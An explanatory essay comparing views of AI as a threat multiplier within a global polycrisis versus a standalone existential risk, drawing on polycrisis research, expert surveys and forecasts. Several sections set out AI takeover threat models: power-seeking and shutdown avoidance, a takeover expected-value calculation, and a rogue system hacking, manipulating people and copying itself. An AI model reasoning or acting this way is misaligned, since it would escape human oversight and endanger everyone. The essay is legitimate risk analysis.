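# Is AI a threat multiplier within a global polycrisis or a standalone risk?

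## What it means to call AI a threat multiplier

Researchers who study global catastrophe disagree about how artificial intelligence might contribute to one. Some regard AI chiefly as a threat multiplier that makes other dangers, such as war, pandemics or failing institutions, more likely or more severe. Others regard it as a standalone risk that could cause a catastrophe with no other crisis under way. They usually describe a highly capable system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and say it could gain enough power to control society against human interests. The worst outcome on either view is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

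The term "polycrisis" began in French complexity theory and spread through European Union politics, while "threat multiplier" began in American military thinking about climate change. Some of the disagreement about AI comes from assumptions built into these terms.

### Polycrisis

In *Capitalism and the polycrisis*, Palley (2026) traces the word "polycrisis" to a 1993 work by the French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern. They held that the planet's most vital problem was the entanglement of its problems, antagonisms and runaway processes, rather than any single threat. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, borrowed the word to describe the migration crisis, financial crisis and Brexit that the European Union faced at the same time.

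The economic historian Adam Tooze brought the idea of a polycrisis to a wide audience. His Financial Times column *Welcome to the world of the polycrisis* (2022) described disparate shocks whose combined effect is "even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts". One example was a bond market panic that had just brought down a British government. Tooze attributed the panic partly to market discipline, but wrote that investors were already nervous because the state had taken on a huge energy subsidy bill while the Bank of England planned to reduce its holdings of bonds bought during the pandemic.

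Tooze's column did not mention AI and appeared a month before ChatGPT's release, but one of its arguments is relevant to AI risk. Tooze wrote that in the 1970s people of any politics could blame their worries on a single cause and so imagine a single sweeping solution, whereas the crises of the past fifteen years allow neither. A reader who takes that as a general truth about the modern world will be slow to believe that one technology could end it.

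The word "polycrisis" caught on at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, largely as a buzzword. To make it usable for research, *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) defines a global polycrisis as a "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that makes humanity's prospects markedly worse. It defines a crisis as a sudden event or series of events that badly harms a large number of people in a fairly short time. A near miss such as the Cuban Missile Crisis therefore counts only as an acute risk of a crisis. To form a polycrisis, crises must affect one another rather than merely coincide, and their combined harm must differ from the harm they would have caused separately. The combined harm is usually worse.

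Lawrence and colleagues explain the start of a crisis as a combination of stresses and a trigger. A stress is a slow process, such as rising inequality, debt or warming, that weakens a system's resilience over years or decades. A trigger is a fast event, such as a price spike or an uprising, that pushes the weakened system into crisis. They compare the system to a ball in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a smaller knock sends the ball out. Several systems can fail together because they share a stress, because one failure causes the next, or because two failing systems make each other worse. Climate heating, for instance, makes outbreaks of animal-borne disease more likely, which links extreme weather to pandemics.

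Their list of the crises in the present polycrisis does not include AI, although the Cascade Institute, where three of the six authors work, describes AI as a stress. A polycrisis could be a long, widespread decline in the quality of life rather than an existential catastrophe. It could also kill everyone, but even then it would involve several crises, whereas an asteroid could kill everyone on its own. The standalone view holds that misaligned AI could do the same.

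Some critics object that the word "polycrisis" hides the capitalist interests behind the crises. Palley argues that treating the crises as unlucky "bad apples" overlooks the "bad barrel", an economic system that keeps producing them. Others say that intersecting crises are nothing new. Lawrence and colleagues concede two earlier cases within fifty years, the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09, but reply that the world is now far more tightly connected. The value of world merchandise trade, at current prices, grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022. That growth shows more connection, but it doesn't by itself show that the connections now spread more harm than they absorb.

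Polycrisis scholars also distinguish a polycrisis, which is harm already happening across several systems, from "systemic risk", by which they mean the chance that an entire system breaks down. In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means risk from the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### From climate to AI

In 2007, a military advisory board led by Sherri Goodman at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, coined the term "threat multiplier". *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"* (Goodman and Baudu, 2023) explains that the term describes how the effects of climate change interact with existing threats and sources of instability and can make them worse. On this view, drought may push a fragile state closer to civil war, though it does not start the war.

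The phrase was also a defence against critics. According to Busby (2020), in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security*, people use it to avoid the charge of environmental determinism, the idea that climate change "somehow on its own" causes insecurity. The phrase therefore implies that climate change does not cause insecurity by itself, which was a prudent qualification for climate security. But people disagree about whether AI can cause a catastrophe on its own, and applying the phrase to AI with the same implication assumes that it cannot.

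A formula common in national security work makes the difference easier to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank study paid for by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, uses it as a working model:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A threat is an actor with the intent and capability to do harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm through, and the consequence is the damage done. AI can increase all three. It may help an attacker, add opaque software to a power grid, or shorten the time left to respond. A pure multiplier would add no risk if there were no other threats, but an AI system that became a threat in its own right would add risk even then.

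### Three claims under one phrase

People who call AI a threat multiplier may mean any of three things:

- AI worsens other crises.
- Most of AI's catastrophic risk runs through other crises.
- AI could not cause a catastrophe alone.

Let *A* be the probability of a catastrophe that AI helps cause and that would not have happened without some other crisis. Let *S* be the probability of a catastrophe that AI causes with no other crisis needed. The claim that AI worsens other crises badly enough to matter here means that *A* > 0. The claim that most of the risk depends on other crises means that *A* > *S*. The standalone view is that *S* > 0, and denying that AI could cause a catastrophe alone means holding that *S* = 0.

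If, for example, *A* were 6% and *S* were 2%, three quarters of the danger from AI would come from its worsening other crises. The remaining 2% would still be an enormous standalone risk if the outcome were extinction. The view that AI is a standalone risk would be wrong only if *S* were zero.

The claim that *S* is exactly zero is hard to defend because AI is still changing. The claim that *S* is too small to guide policy is more defensible, but it is a forecast about what AI systems will become able to do. People also disagree about whether *A* exceeds *S*, which affects where money and attention should go. That disagreement is about proportions, so someone who thinks takeover by misaligned AI accounts for nearly all the danger can still agree that AI makes wars and pandemics worse.

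### Who holds which claim

Some existential-risk research supports the idea that AI worsens other crises. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI can raise the total risk from all sources by damaging the politics needed to respond to them. Polarisation makes elected representatives less willing to compromise, and an arms race draws attention and resources away from other dangers.

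The financier George Soros went further in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?* (2023), calling AI the "main source" of the polycrisis, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He argued that AI is good at producing instruments of surveillance and control, so it strengthens closed societies and poses "a mortal threat to open societies". He gave no measure for ranking AI above climate change, and the essay is best read as a political judgement made about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Soros also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that a machine smarter than humans would find that it "achieves its goals better if it becomes more powerful", which is an argument for AI as a standalone risk. He evidently saw no conflict between the two arguments.

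Tooze came to AI later, through its financing. In *Polycrisis revisited*, Tooze (2025) conceded that "polycrisis" "no longer seems so apt" as a general description, because talk of impersonal forces was unconvincing when particular people and networks were driving events. *Malign coincidence* then described an alliance between Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the companies behind the trillion-dollar AI build-out. By the summer of 2026, in *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI* (Chartbook newsletter 456), Tooze (2026) counted AI among several "divergent, incongruent but overlapping shocks", which also included China's growth and the wars of middle-sized powers.

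*Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) compares AI to the atom bomb, since in both cases people kept developing a technology whose effects they could not calculate. Tooze stresses a difference in who has control. States ran the bomb projects, while private investors and entrepreneurs drive AI, and much of the American public now has savings that depend on the result. Tooze writes of "world-threatening technologies" fuelled by greed and junk bonds, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a claim about why nobody stops, and it would hold whether the eventual harm came through other crises or from AI directly. Tooze's answer to whether AI will transform the world at all is "We don't know."

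Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, centres his analysis on the economy, which he calls the Superorganism, a growth-seeking whole that runs on fossil energy. He describes AI as its new "cognitive layer". In a 2026 episode, he discussed an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likened powerful AI to a country of geniuses in a data centre. Hagens objected that such a country would need energy, water, copper and silver, and asked whether it "accelerates us towards limits rather than away from them". He speculated that heavily indebted governments may feel they have no choice but to bet on AI-driven growth.

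Hagens draws on Daniel Schmachtenberger, who uses the term "metacrisis" for the drivers that separate crises share. By Hagens's account, Schmachtenberger argues that a species with this much power needs wisdom, and that every tradition's idea of wisdom includes restraint. The present economy mostly rewards speed and power, so AI strengthens the tendency that most needs restraint.

This comes close to saying that most of AI's danger comes from worsening an existing crisis. Hagens cites the systems scientist Dennis Meadows for the principle that new tools amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. Yet the same episode endorses the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of the standalone view, that AI systems are "grown, not built" and may have strange drives of their own. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because a system with its own drives would do more than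 amplify its holder's priorities, and it could do damage even in a well-run economy.

Scholars of AI ethics start from harm that is already visible. They tend to see AI entrenching existing injustices and adding to ecological damage, and they suspect that talk of future superintelligence distracts from these harms. *Public Computing Intellectuals in the Age of AI Crisis* (2024) places AI in a "procession of crises" after police violence against racial minorities and the covid pandemic, and notes that famous warnings about AI overlords concern "hypothetical far-future" capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists describes similar priorities among adherents of what it calls the "mirage" view, who worry about bias, labour exploitation, environmental damage and systems that do not work.

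A complaint about attention does not rule out a standalone catastrophe. The mirage view comes close to ruling one out, because its adherents regard humans as the only actors and expect the limits of today's systems to last. That expectation has looked steadily weaker as AI has improved. Some writers on the polycrisis lean towards the mirage view without committing to it. Sahay's introduction to *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (2026), an interview with the political scientist, contrasts Farrell's idea of AI as a "social technology", comparable to markets or bureaucracies, with "scifi-infused visions" of runaway machine intelligence. In ADD's *AI and the Polycrisis* (2026), the Danish-based scholar Alf Rehn compares AI agents to the cartoon Minions because both are fast, skilled, numerous and often stupid. Rehn thinks this is a better guide than a single malevolent machine, but he is describing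 "contemporary AI", so the comparison does not settle anything about later systems.

Some existential-risk researchers consider AI a standalone risk because they expect it to become an actor itself. As the Federation of American Scientists summarises their reasoning, a system with almost any ambitious goal may have reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A widely signed statement from the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Plan C's *The Gamble*, ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement treats AI as a separate risk but does not rule out that it might also worsen the other two.

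*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a risk that fits neither label well. In this model, AI itself generates harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment, which together cause an existential catastrophe because their combined effect far exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent has an insatiable appetite for resources. These assumptions set AI takeover aside without arguing against it, and Bales wants readers to consider the polycrisis model "alongside worries about AI takeover".

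In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between decisive risk, an abrupt AI catastrophe, and accumulative risk, which builds up from many smaller AI-driven disruptions. In one example, governments expand AI surveillance, citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round. Such a process can begin without a war or pandemic already under way, so the resulting catastrophe would start as a standalone AI risk but spread as a polycrisis.

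## Theoretical arguments for amplification and for a standalone catastrophe

### AI as a stress on other systems

In the Cascade Institute's account, crises begin when slow stresses weaken a system until a fast trigger tips it over. This account offers a simple argument that AI amplifies other dangers. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) identifies 14 stresses now acting on nine global systems: climate, ecology, economy, infrastructure, health, food, energy, social order and governance within states, and the world order between them. The stresses include climate heating, economic inequality and the spread of AI.

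They argue that AI first strains infrastructure, as hospitals, power companies and supply chains hand tasks to opaque software, and from there affects five other systems. Employers replace workers, which widens inequality. Rival states race to develop AI and take fewer precautions. Propagandists and authoritarian governments gain tools for misinformation and surveillance, while data centres use large amounts of energy and of water that farms also need. None of these effects is a catastrophe in itself, but together they leave societies less able to absorb shocks. A market panic or border clash that governments could once have contained may then become a crisis.

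AI affects six of the nine systems, the same number as climate heating, and no stress on the list affects more. The authors caution that the count measures "breadth (but not severity)". It also depends on which effects they include. They report that data centres' carbon emissions could more than double by 2030, yet they don't list climate among the systems that AI affects. The count is good evidence that AI affects many systems, but it shows little about how much harm AI will do.

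Lawrence, Shipman and Collins also warn against "trigger fixation", the habit of blaming a crisis on the event that set it off. Several Canadian leaders blamed the record wildfires of 2023 on lightning and campfires, although climate change and poor forest management had made such fires far more destructive. As long as stresses keep growing, the authors argue, some trigger will come along. This argument is persuasive for small triggers such as lightning strikes. But a large enough shock could break a healthy system, and people who regard AI as a standalone risk think a misaligned system would be such a shock. The Cascade authors allow for this possibility, writing that AI creates "non-negligible existential risks" through either an abrupt catastrophe or cumulative processes.

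Normal accident theory, which the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI, helps explain why a strained system may fail without anyone intending it. Where components interact in unexpected ways and processes are tightly coupled, small faults combine and spread faster than operators can diagnose them. AI adds complexity and speed. A rival theory draws on the examples of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where disciplined organisations have run hazardous systems safely for long periods. The Federation doubts that this record will carry over easily to AI, because many separate organisations deploy it, often in competition and with no common safety culture.

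### Crises that AI itself creates

Bales explains in more detail how separate harms could add up to an existential catastrophe. The scenario starts with dispersed power, manageable change and no insatiable AI agents. Bales drops these three assumptions when describing where the process could end, after AI has become far more capable and central to the economy, the military and research.

The model consists of three claims, which Bales labels HARMS, INTERACTION and CATASTROPHE. HARMS means that AI causes several distinct kinds of damage. Criminals and states misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI systems controlling infrastructure fail by accident, and automation lowers wages and concentrates wealth. INTERACTION means that these harms compound one another. Bales could have argued for this pair by pair, since a cyberattack might, for example, release the design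 of an AI-developed weapon. The main argument is more general: some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with all the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract. People shut out of the elite try to overthrow it, and the conflict weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, much as covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
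- Wealth protects elites from the damage, so the people with most power to act have least reason to.
- Disinformation and very rapid change leave people unable to agree on what is going wrong.

CATASTROPHE means that the combined harm becomes existential, and Bales sees three ways this could happen. Power could become permanently concentrated in a dictatorship or a few corporations. Competition could push institutions to delegate more and more decisions to AI until humans no longer steer society, even though no system seized control. AI systems could also take over deliberately.

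Bales likens the exercise to NASA's study of how a mission might fail, which looks for plausible failures and doesn't try to prove that one will happen, so the model doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. It also leaves out most of AI's benefits because Bales wants to examine the worst cases. The argument for INTERACTION is the strongest part, since the pandemic gave a real example of overloaded institutions. The step to CATASTROPHE is more speculative, as Bales acknowledges, because it requires the damage to be permanent as well as severe.

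The same difficulty arises for Kasirzadeh, whose accumulative hypothesis has a similar structure. She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have destroyed public trust, and insecure household devices have given criminals a way into critical networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that distrust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

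Critics can object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as covid did. This is a good answer to the claim that a collapse would stay local, but a weaker one to the claim that survivors would recover, because connection explains how far damage spreads and not why it would be permanent.

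Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, emphasize incentives. They argue that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents misses what they call structural risks. They ask whether AI sharpens the trade-off between private gain and public harm, or makes a competition look winner-take-all. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a state locate its rival's missiles, the rival might feel pressure to launch early in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed and nobody meant to start a war.

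### Crises with other causes

The deterrence example differs from most of what Bales and Kasirzadeh describe because nuclear arsenals exist without AI, whereas the disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks in their models come largely from AI. Even the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is an AI-driven attack. Evidence for their models is therefore evidence that AI could produce a polycrisis, which is different from AI making existing dangers worse. Bales addresses that second possibility mainly in a footnote, noting that a society less able to respond would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war.

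*Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presents a project that studies all global catastrophic risks together to estimate the total risk. Baum's team at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute combines quantitative risk analysis with qualitative reasoning. Adding up separate estimates could miss the danger that one catastrophe makes another more likely or harder to survive.

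Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, distinguishes three ways events could combine to cause extinction. Several disasters might each reduce the population, as when a pandemic follows a nuclear war. One event might make possible an extinction that could not otherwise have happened. Or extinction might require two events together. AI could contribute to any of these combinations. ALLFED, an organisation that prepares for global food shortages, calls AI a "risk factor" because it may heighten nuclear tensions and make bioweapons easier to engineer.

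A scenario can involve more than one crisis and still be a standalone AI risk. In one of Brennan's examples, a misaligned AI system commissions a laboratory to make a pandemic pathogen and uses it as a weapon. This is a standalone risk because no pandemic had to be under way beforehand. If the AI system had succeeded only because a natural pandemic had already emptied hospitals and governments, the catastrophe would have depended on another crisis.

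### The possibility that crises bring reform

All these arguments for amplification assume that harm makes societies less able to cope, but it can have the opposite effect. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI could strengthen government or help cyber defenders more than attackers. If such benefits were large enough, AI would reduce the total danger from other crises even while making some of them worse.

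Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who take AI takeover seriously, argue in *AI Survival Stories* that an accident is more likely than calm reflection to lead to a ban on dangerous AI research. Vredenburgh agrees when the threat is abrupt, but doubts that accidents would have this effect when risks accumulate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks let their cash reserves fall over decades. As long as most still had enough cash, a bank in difficulty could borrow from another, so small failures did not prompt stricter rules and the system looked robust until it was close to collapse.

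Vredenburgh's point also weakens appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that decision-makers should avoid actions with a sufficient chance of very serious harm. Each new AI deployment may add so little risk that it passes the test, even though all of them together would fail it. The point is a good reply to anyone who expects accidents to warn us of slow erosion in time. It applies less well to wars and pandemics, which nobody can overlook. Reform after those events depends on whether institutions still have the capacity to carry it out. Bales's argument about exhaustion gives a reason to doubt that they would, but it does not show that they would fail.

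### The argument for a standalone catastrophe

Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith developed academic versions of the case for a standalone catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares also make. In outline it has four steps:

1. AI systems become capable enough to overpower humanity.
2. At least one of them has goals that conflict with human interests.
3. That system has an incentive to gain power.
4. Humans are unable to stop it.

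Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways AI could become capable enough to be dangerous. If AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, which could lead to intelligence far beyond the human level. Alternatively, millions of systems of roughly human ability might come to run much of the economy and many weapons, and their numbers would make them dangerous. The main objection is that scientific barriers will prevent this. Intelligence may be a bundle of abilities that do not all improve together, and larger language models may never learn to plan well or may run short of human data. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such obstacles are more likely to hold AI back for decades than for millennia. Doubts about planning have also weakened as AI has improved. A worldwide ban could stop progress before AI becomes this capable, but each country would be tempted to keep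 the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

The step about goals starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. High intelligence alone would therefore not make a system share human values or oppose them. Critics object that the thesis shows only that dangerous goals are possible, and that developers will avoid building systems that have them. Bales suggests that current methods may naturally produce agents with limited aims, or that customers may prefer such agents because those with unlimited aims behave unpredictably. Cappelen and colleagues still expect conflict, because humans and AI systems would compete for scarce resources and humans would try to keep AI under control. Theory alone cannot establish how often training produces dangerous goals, so this step depends largely on experiments.

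Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's term for the incentive to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever the final goal. In one thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills humans without malice, because they might switch it off and their bodies contain usable material.

An obvious objection is that power can be useful without being worth the risk of seizing it. Suppose that a system would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* from a failed one, and that its chance of success is *p*. The attempt is worthwhile only if

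*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If the loss from failure would be four times the gain from success, the system should attempt takeover only when its probability of success, *p*, exceeds 80%. A system with modest goals gains little from extra power, so it should try only if success is nearly certain. The argument is strongest for systems with very ambitious goals, so Bales largely sets takeover aside by assuming that no agent is insatiable.

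The last step depends on whether humans could still intervene. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a rogue system could act without an army of robots by breaking into computers, acquiring money, manipulating people and copying itself across vulnerable networks. Kasirzadeh describes how its advantage might grow, as more computing power would make the system more capable and help it obtain even more computing power. Cappelen and colleagues argue that safeguards must become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but that no safeguard can be perfectly reliable.

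Sceptics reply that humans would have AI tools of their own and could resist. The outcome then depends on whether those tools are trustworthy, whether defenders notice the attempt early, and how much of the world's infrastructure a single system can reach. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, an abrupt catastrophe requires dense connections between AI and critical systems, with few checks to slow the damage. Even a standalone catastrophe, which needs no other crisis, depends on there being systems that AI can take over.

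Cappelen and colleagues ask instead what would have to go right. They identify four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive: a technical barrier, a ban, safe goals and effective oversight. If, for illustration, each layer had a 50% chance of holding after the earlier ones failed, the chance of all four failing would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be 0.16%. Cappelen and colleagues think that optimists need unreasonable confidence to dismiss the risk, but the estimate depends heavily on how much confidence in each layer is reasonable.

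Vredenburgh objects that the four layers protect mainly against an abrupt catastrophe. A technical barrier might prevent superintelligence, but less capable AI could still spread through banks, armies and governments and make them fragile. So someone who rejects the first step of the takeover argument still has to answer Bales and Kasirzadeh's argument.

### Comparing the two risks

The Federation of American Scientists' formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, shows how moderate effects can compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the product would rise by

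1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728

or about 73%. The compounding also works in reverse. Vaccination greatly reduced the risk from polio by making people less vulnerable, although the virus still exists. The Federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb, since the factors affect one another. Attackers adapt to new defences, for instance, and poor oversight of a powerful AI system could turn a vulnerability into a threat.

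How much a 73% increase adds in absolute terms depends on how large the risk was to begin with. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose all other catastrophic risks come to 2% over some period and AI multiplies them by 1.5. The total becomes 3%, so amplification adds one percentage point. The table compares that increase with three possible values for the standalone risk, assuming the risks are small enough to add.

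| Standalone AI risk | Added by worsening other risks | Total added by AI | Share that depends on other crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 9% |

More generally, if other risks total *B* and AI multiplies them by *m*, amplification adds *B* × (*m* − 1). If *B* is 2% and the standalone risk is 10%, AI would have to make the other risks more than six times as large for amplification to be the greater danger. If the standalone risk is 0.1%, AI would only have to increase the other risks by just over 5% of their original size. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of the standalone risk as well as evidence that AI worsens other crises.

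The table also separates the two kinds of risk, but Bales gives a strong reason to think they are connected. A society in polycrisis may already have handed much of its power to AI systems, so a takeover would require less capability. Its institutions would also be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Both changes raise the chance of success, *p*, so an attempt might be worthwhile even for a system with fairly modest ambitions.

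Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of takeover is 1% in a stable world and 4% in a world in crisis, and that the chance of such a crisis is 30%. The overall chance of takeover is then

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%

One percentage point of this risk is standalone, because it would remain even if the crisis never happened. The other 0.9 points come from takeovers that succeed only because society is already in crisis. On these figures, preventing wars and pandemics would remove almost half the risk of AI takeover, even if AI systems became no safer.

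## Expert judgement, system models and historical comparison

Nobody can directly measure how much danger AI adds by worsening other crises or poses by itself. Researchers have instead surveyed experts, modelled how the world's main systems affect one another, and studied how earlier societies collapsed.

### Surveys of global risk

For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,300 people from its own network in August and September 2025. Of these, 38% were from business and 24% from academia. They rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk. Its severity score was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. Only misinformation and three environmental risks ranked higher over ten years.

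The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low short-term rank. Respondents may think the harm from AI is still distant, or they may count it under other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation. The scores can't show which explanation is right. If the second is, someone who sees AI as a threat multiplier could reasonably give AI a low score and give a high one to misinformation, which ranked second over two years. The ranking would then understate AI's importance where it makes other risks worse.

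Respondents also said which risks lead to others. Inequality was the most interconnected risk for the second year running. The map of their answers links AI to 13 other risks, most closely to misinformation and cyber insecurity. The 13 also include unemployment, inequality, surveillance and disruption to infrastructure, but not armed conflict, infectious disease, or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This counts against the multiplier view, because the missing risks are the ones most likely to kill people on a huge scale. However, a missing link may only mean that respondents thought of other consequences first.

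The report's chapter on AI, "AI at large", does make these connections. In one scenario, an automated warning system misreads a missile test and triggers a response from a rival's AI, starting a war that neither government chose. In another, small groups use AI to design bioweapons. The chapter also explains why inequality matters so much by linking job losses to political polarisation. Lower spending by displaced workers could then cause a recession just when public debt limits what governments can do. The job losses that would start this chain are uncertain. One estimate in the chapter is that the world will gain a net 78 million jobs by 2030, while another is that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within five years.

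The same chapter calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies. The World Economic Forum says this could happen gradually, as AI takes over more of the work of running the economy and government, even without a sudden leap in capability. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, this process could begin without another crisis.

None of this gives a probability of catastrophe. Respondents rated severity, and a "global risk" in the survey need only harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, so a high score could reflect fear of mass unemployment or of extinction. The survey closed before the AI advances of 2026.

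The United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report*, based on 2024 data, covers likelihood and preparedness as well as severity. The people it surveyed in government, business and civil society considered 11 risks both very important and poorly prepared for, including AI and other frontier technologies, a new pandemic and a cybersecurity breakdown. Respondents thought AI and frontier technologies the most likely of all the risks to occur between 2025 and 2031, according to *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a summary from the sustainable-development institute IISD.

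That can be consistent with the 30th place in the other survey, because a harm can be likely without being severe. The UN category is also broader than AI. Neither survey included a question on whether AI would need another crisis to cause its most severe harm.

The Doomsday Clock reflects the judgement of a much smaller group. It began in 1947 as a symbol of nuclear danger. Levy (2026) explains in *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* that it now also covers climate change, biosecurity and disruptive technology. A board of experts sets it each year after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

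The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) calls AI a "significant and disruptive technology" and notes concern about the use of inaccurate language models in critical processes. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) lists the growing use of AI without adequate controls among the reasons the clock moved. In a passage quoted by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, the Bulletin's board says that great-power competition is undermining the cooperation needed to reduce dangers that include nuclear war, climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and the "potential threat" of AI. In this account a political crisis makes AI more dangerous, whereas the usual multiplier claim is that AI makes other crises worse. The board doesn't say how much of the four-second change is due to AI, and seconds to midnight can't be converted into a probability.

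### Forecasts of catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Among AI experts it was 3%.

The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Long discussion did little to close the gap. If those figures referred only to standalone risk, they could lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI is more dangerous on its own or as a threat multiplier. In the earlier illustration, AI added one percentage point by worsening other risks, which is about eight times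 the sceptics' figure but a twentieth of the concerned group's.

However, these figures cover more than standalone risk, because a forecast of catastrophe "from AI" can include a war that AI made worse as well as a takeover in peacetime. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Respondents asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by future AI advances gave a median answer of 5%. Other respondents, asked about the same outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%.

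The second question describes a narrower set of events, so its probability should be no higher than that of the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that wording affects these answers a great deal. Even the narrower question covers a loss of control that happened only because of a war. To separate the two kinds of risk, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe both with and without another major crisis under way. These forecasts also date from 2022 and 2023, when AI was far less capable.

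### The Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute's Polycrisis Core Model combines many separate judgements about how crises affect one another. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, divide the world into 11 systems: the economy, types of government, world order, inequality, conflict, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each can be in one of several states. The global burden of disease, for example, can be low, medium or high. Five systems have five possible states, two have four and four have three, so the number of possible worlds in 2040 is

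5⁵ × 4² × 3⁴ = 4,050,000

The team judged how each state of each system would affect every state of the others. A score of 3 means high confidence that one state promotes another, and −3 means high confidence that it inhibits the other. The scores for one state's effects on another system must add up to zero, so confidence in one outcome has to be balanced by doubt about the alternatives. The matrix contains 1,832 scores.

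The method, called cross-impact balance analysis, then looks for worlds whose parts support one another. This table illustrates it with only two systems, with causes on the left and effects across the top. The score of 3, for failed states fragmenting the world order, comes from the real model, and the other scores are invented.

| | Democracy | State failure | Cooperation | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
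| **Democracy** | | | 1 | −1 |
| **State failure** | | | −3 | 3 |
| **Cooperation** | 1 | −1 | | |
| **Fragmentation** | −2 | 2 | | |

A world of democracies in a fragmented world order is inconsistent, because neither system is in the state that the other promotes. Fragmentation scores 2 for state failure and −2 for democracy, so it pushes governments towards failure. Democracy scores 1 for cooperation and −1 for fragmentation, so it pushes the world order towards cooperation.

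The next step is to change the system under the greatest pressure. This is government, where the gap between the scores is 4, compared with 2 for world order, so state failure replaces democracy. State failure and fragmentation promote each other, so the process stops there. Starting with state failure and cooperation leads to the same result. Democracy with cooperation is also stable, but neither of the two unstable combinations leads to it.

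With all 11 systems, the calculation adds up the effects of the other ten on each one. In the 2025 version, only 11 of the 4 million worlds were stable, and the team merged nine of these because they were so similar, which left three outcomes. Over 3 million of the unstable worlds led to "Illiberal Decline", a world of poverty, authoritarianism and violence. About half a million led to "Mad Max", a general collapse, and about 11,000 led to "Hope", a world with strong democracies and low inequality.

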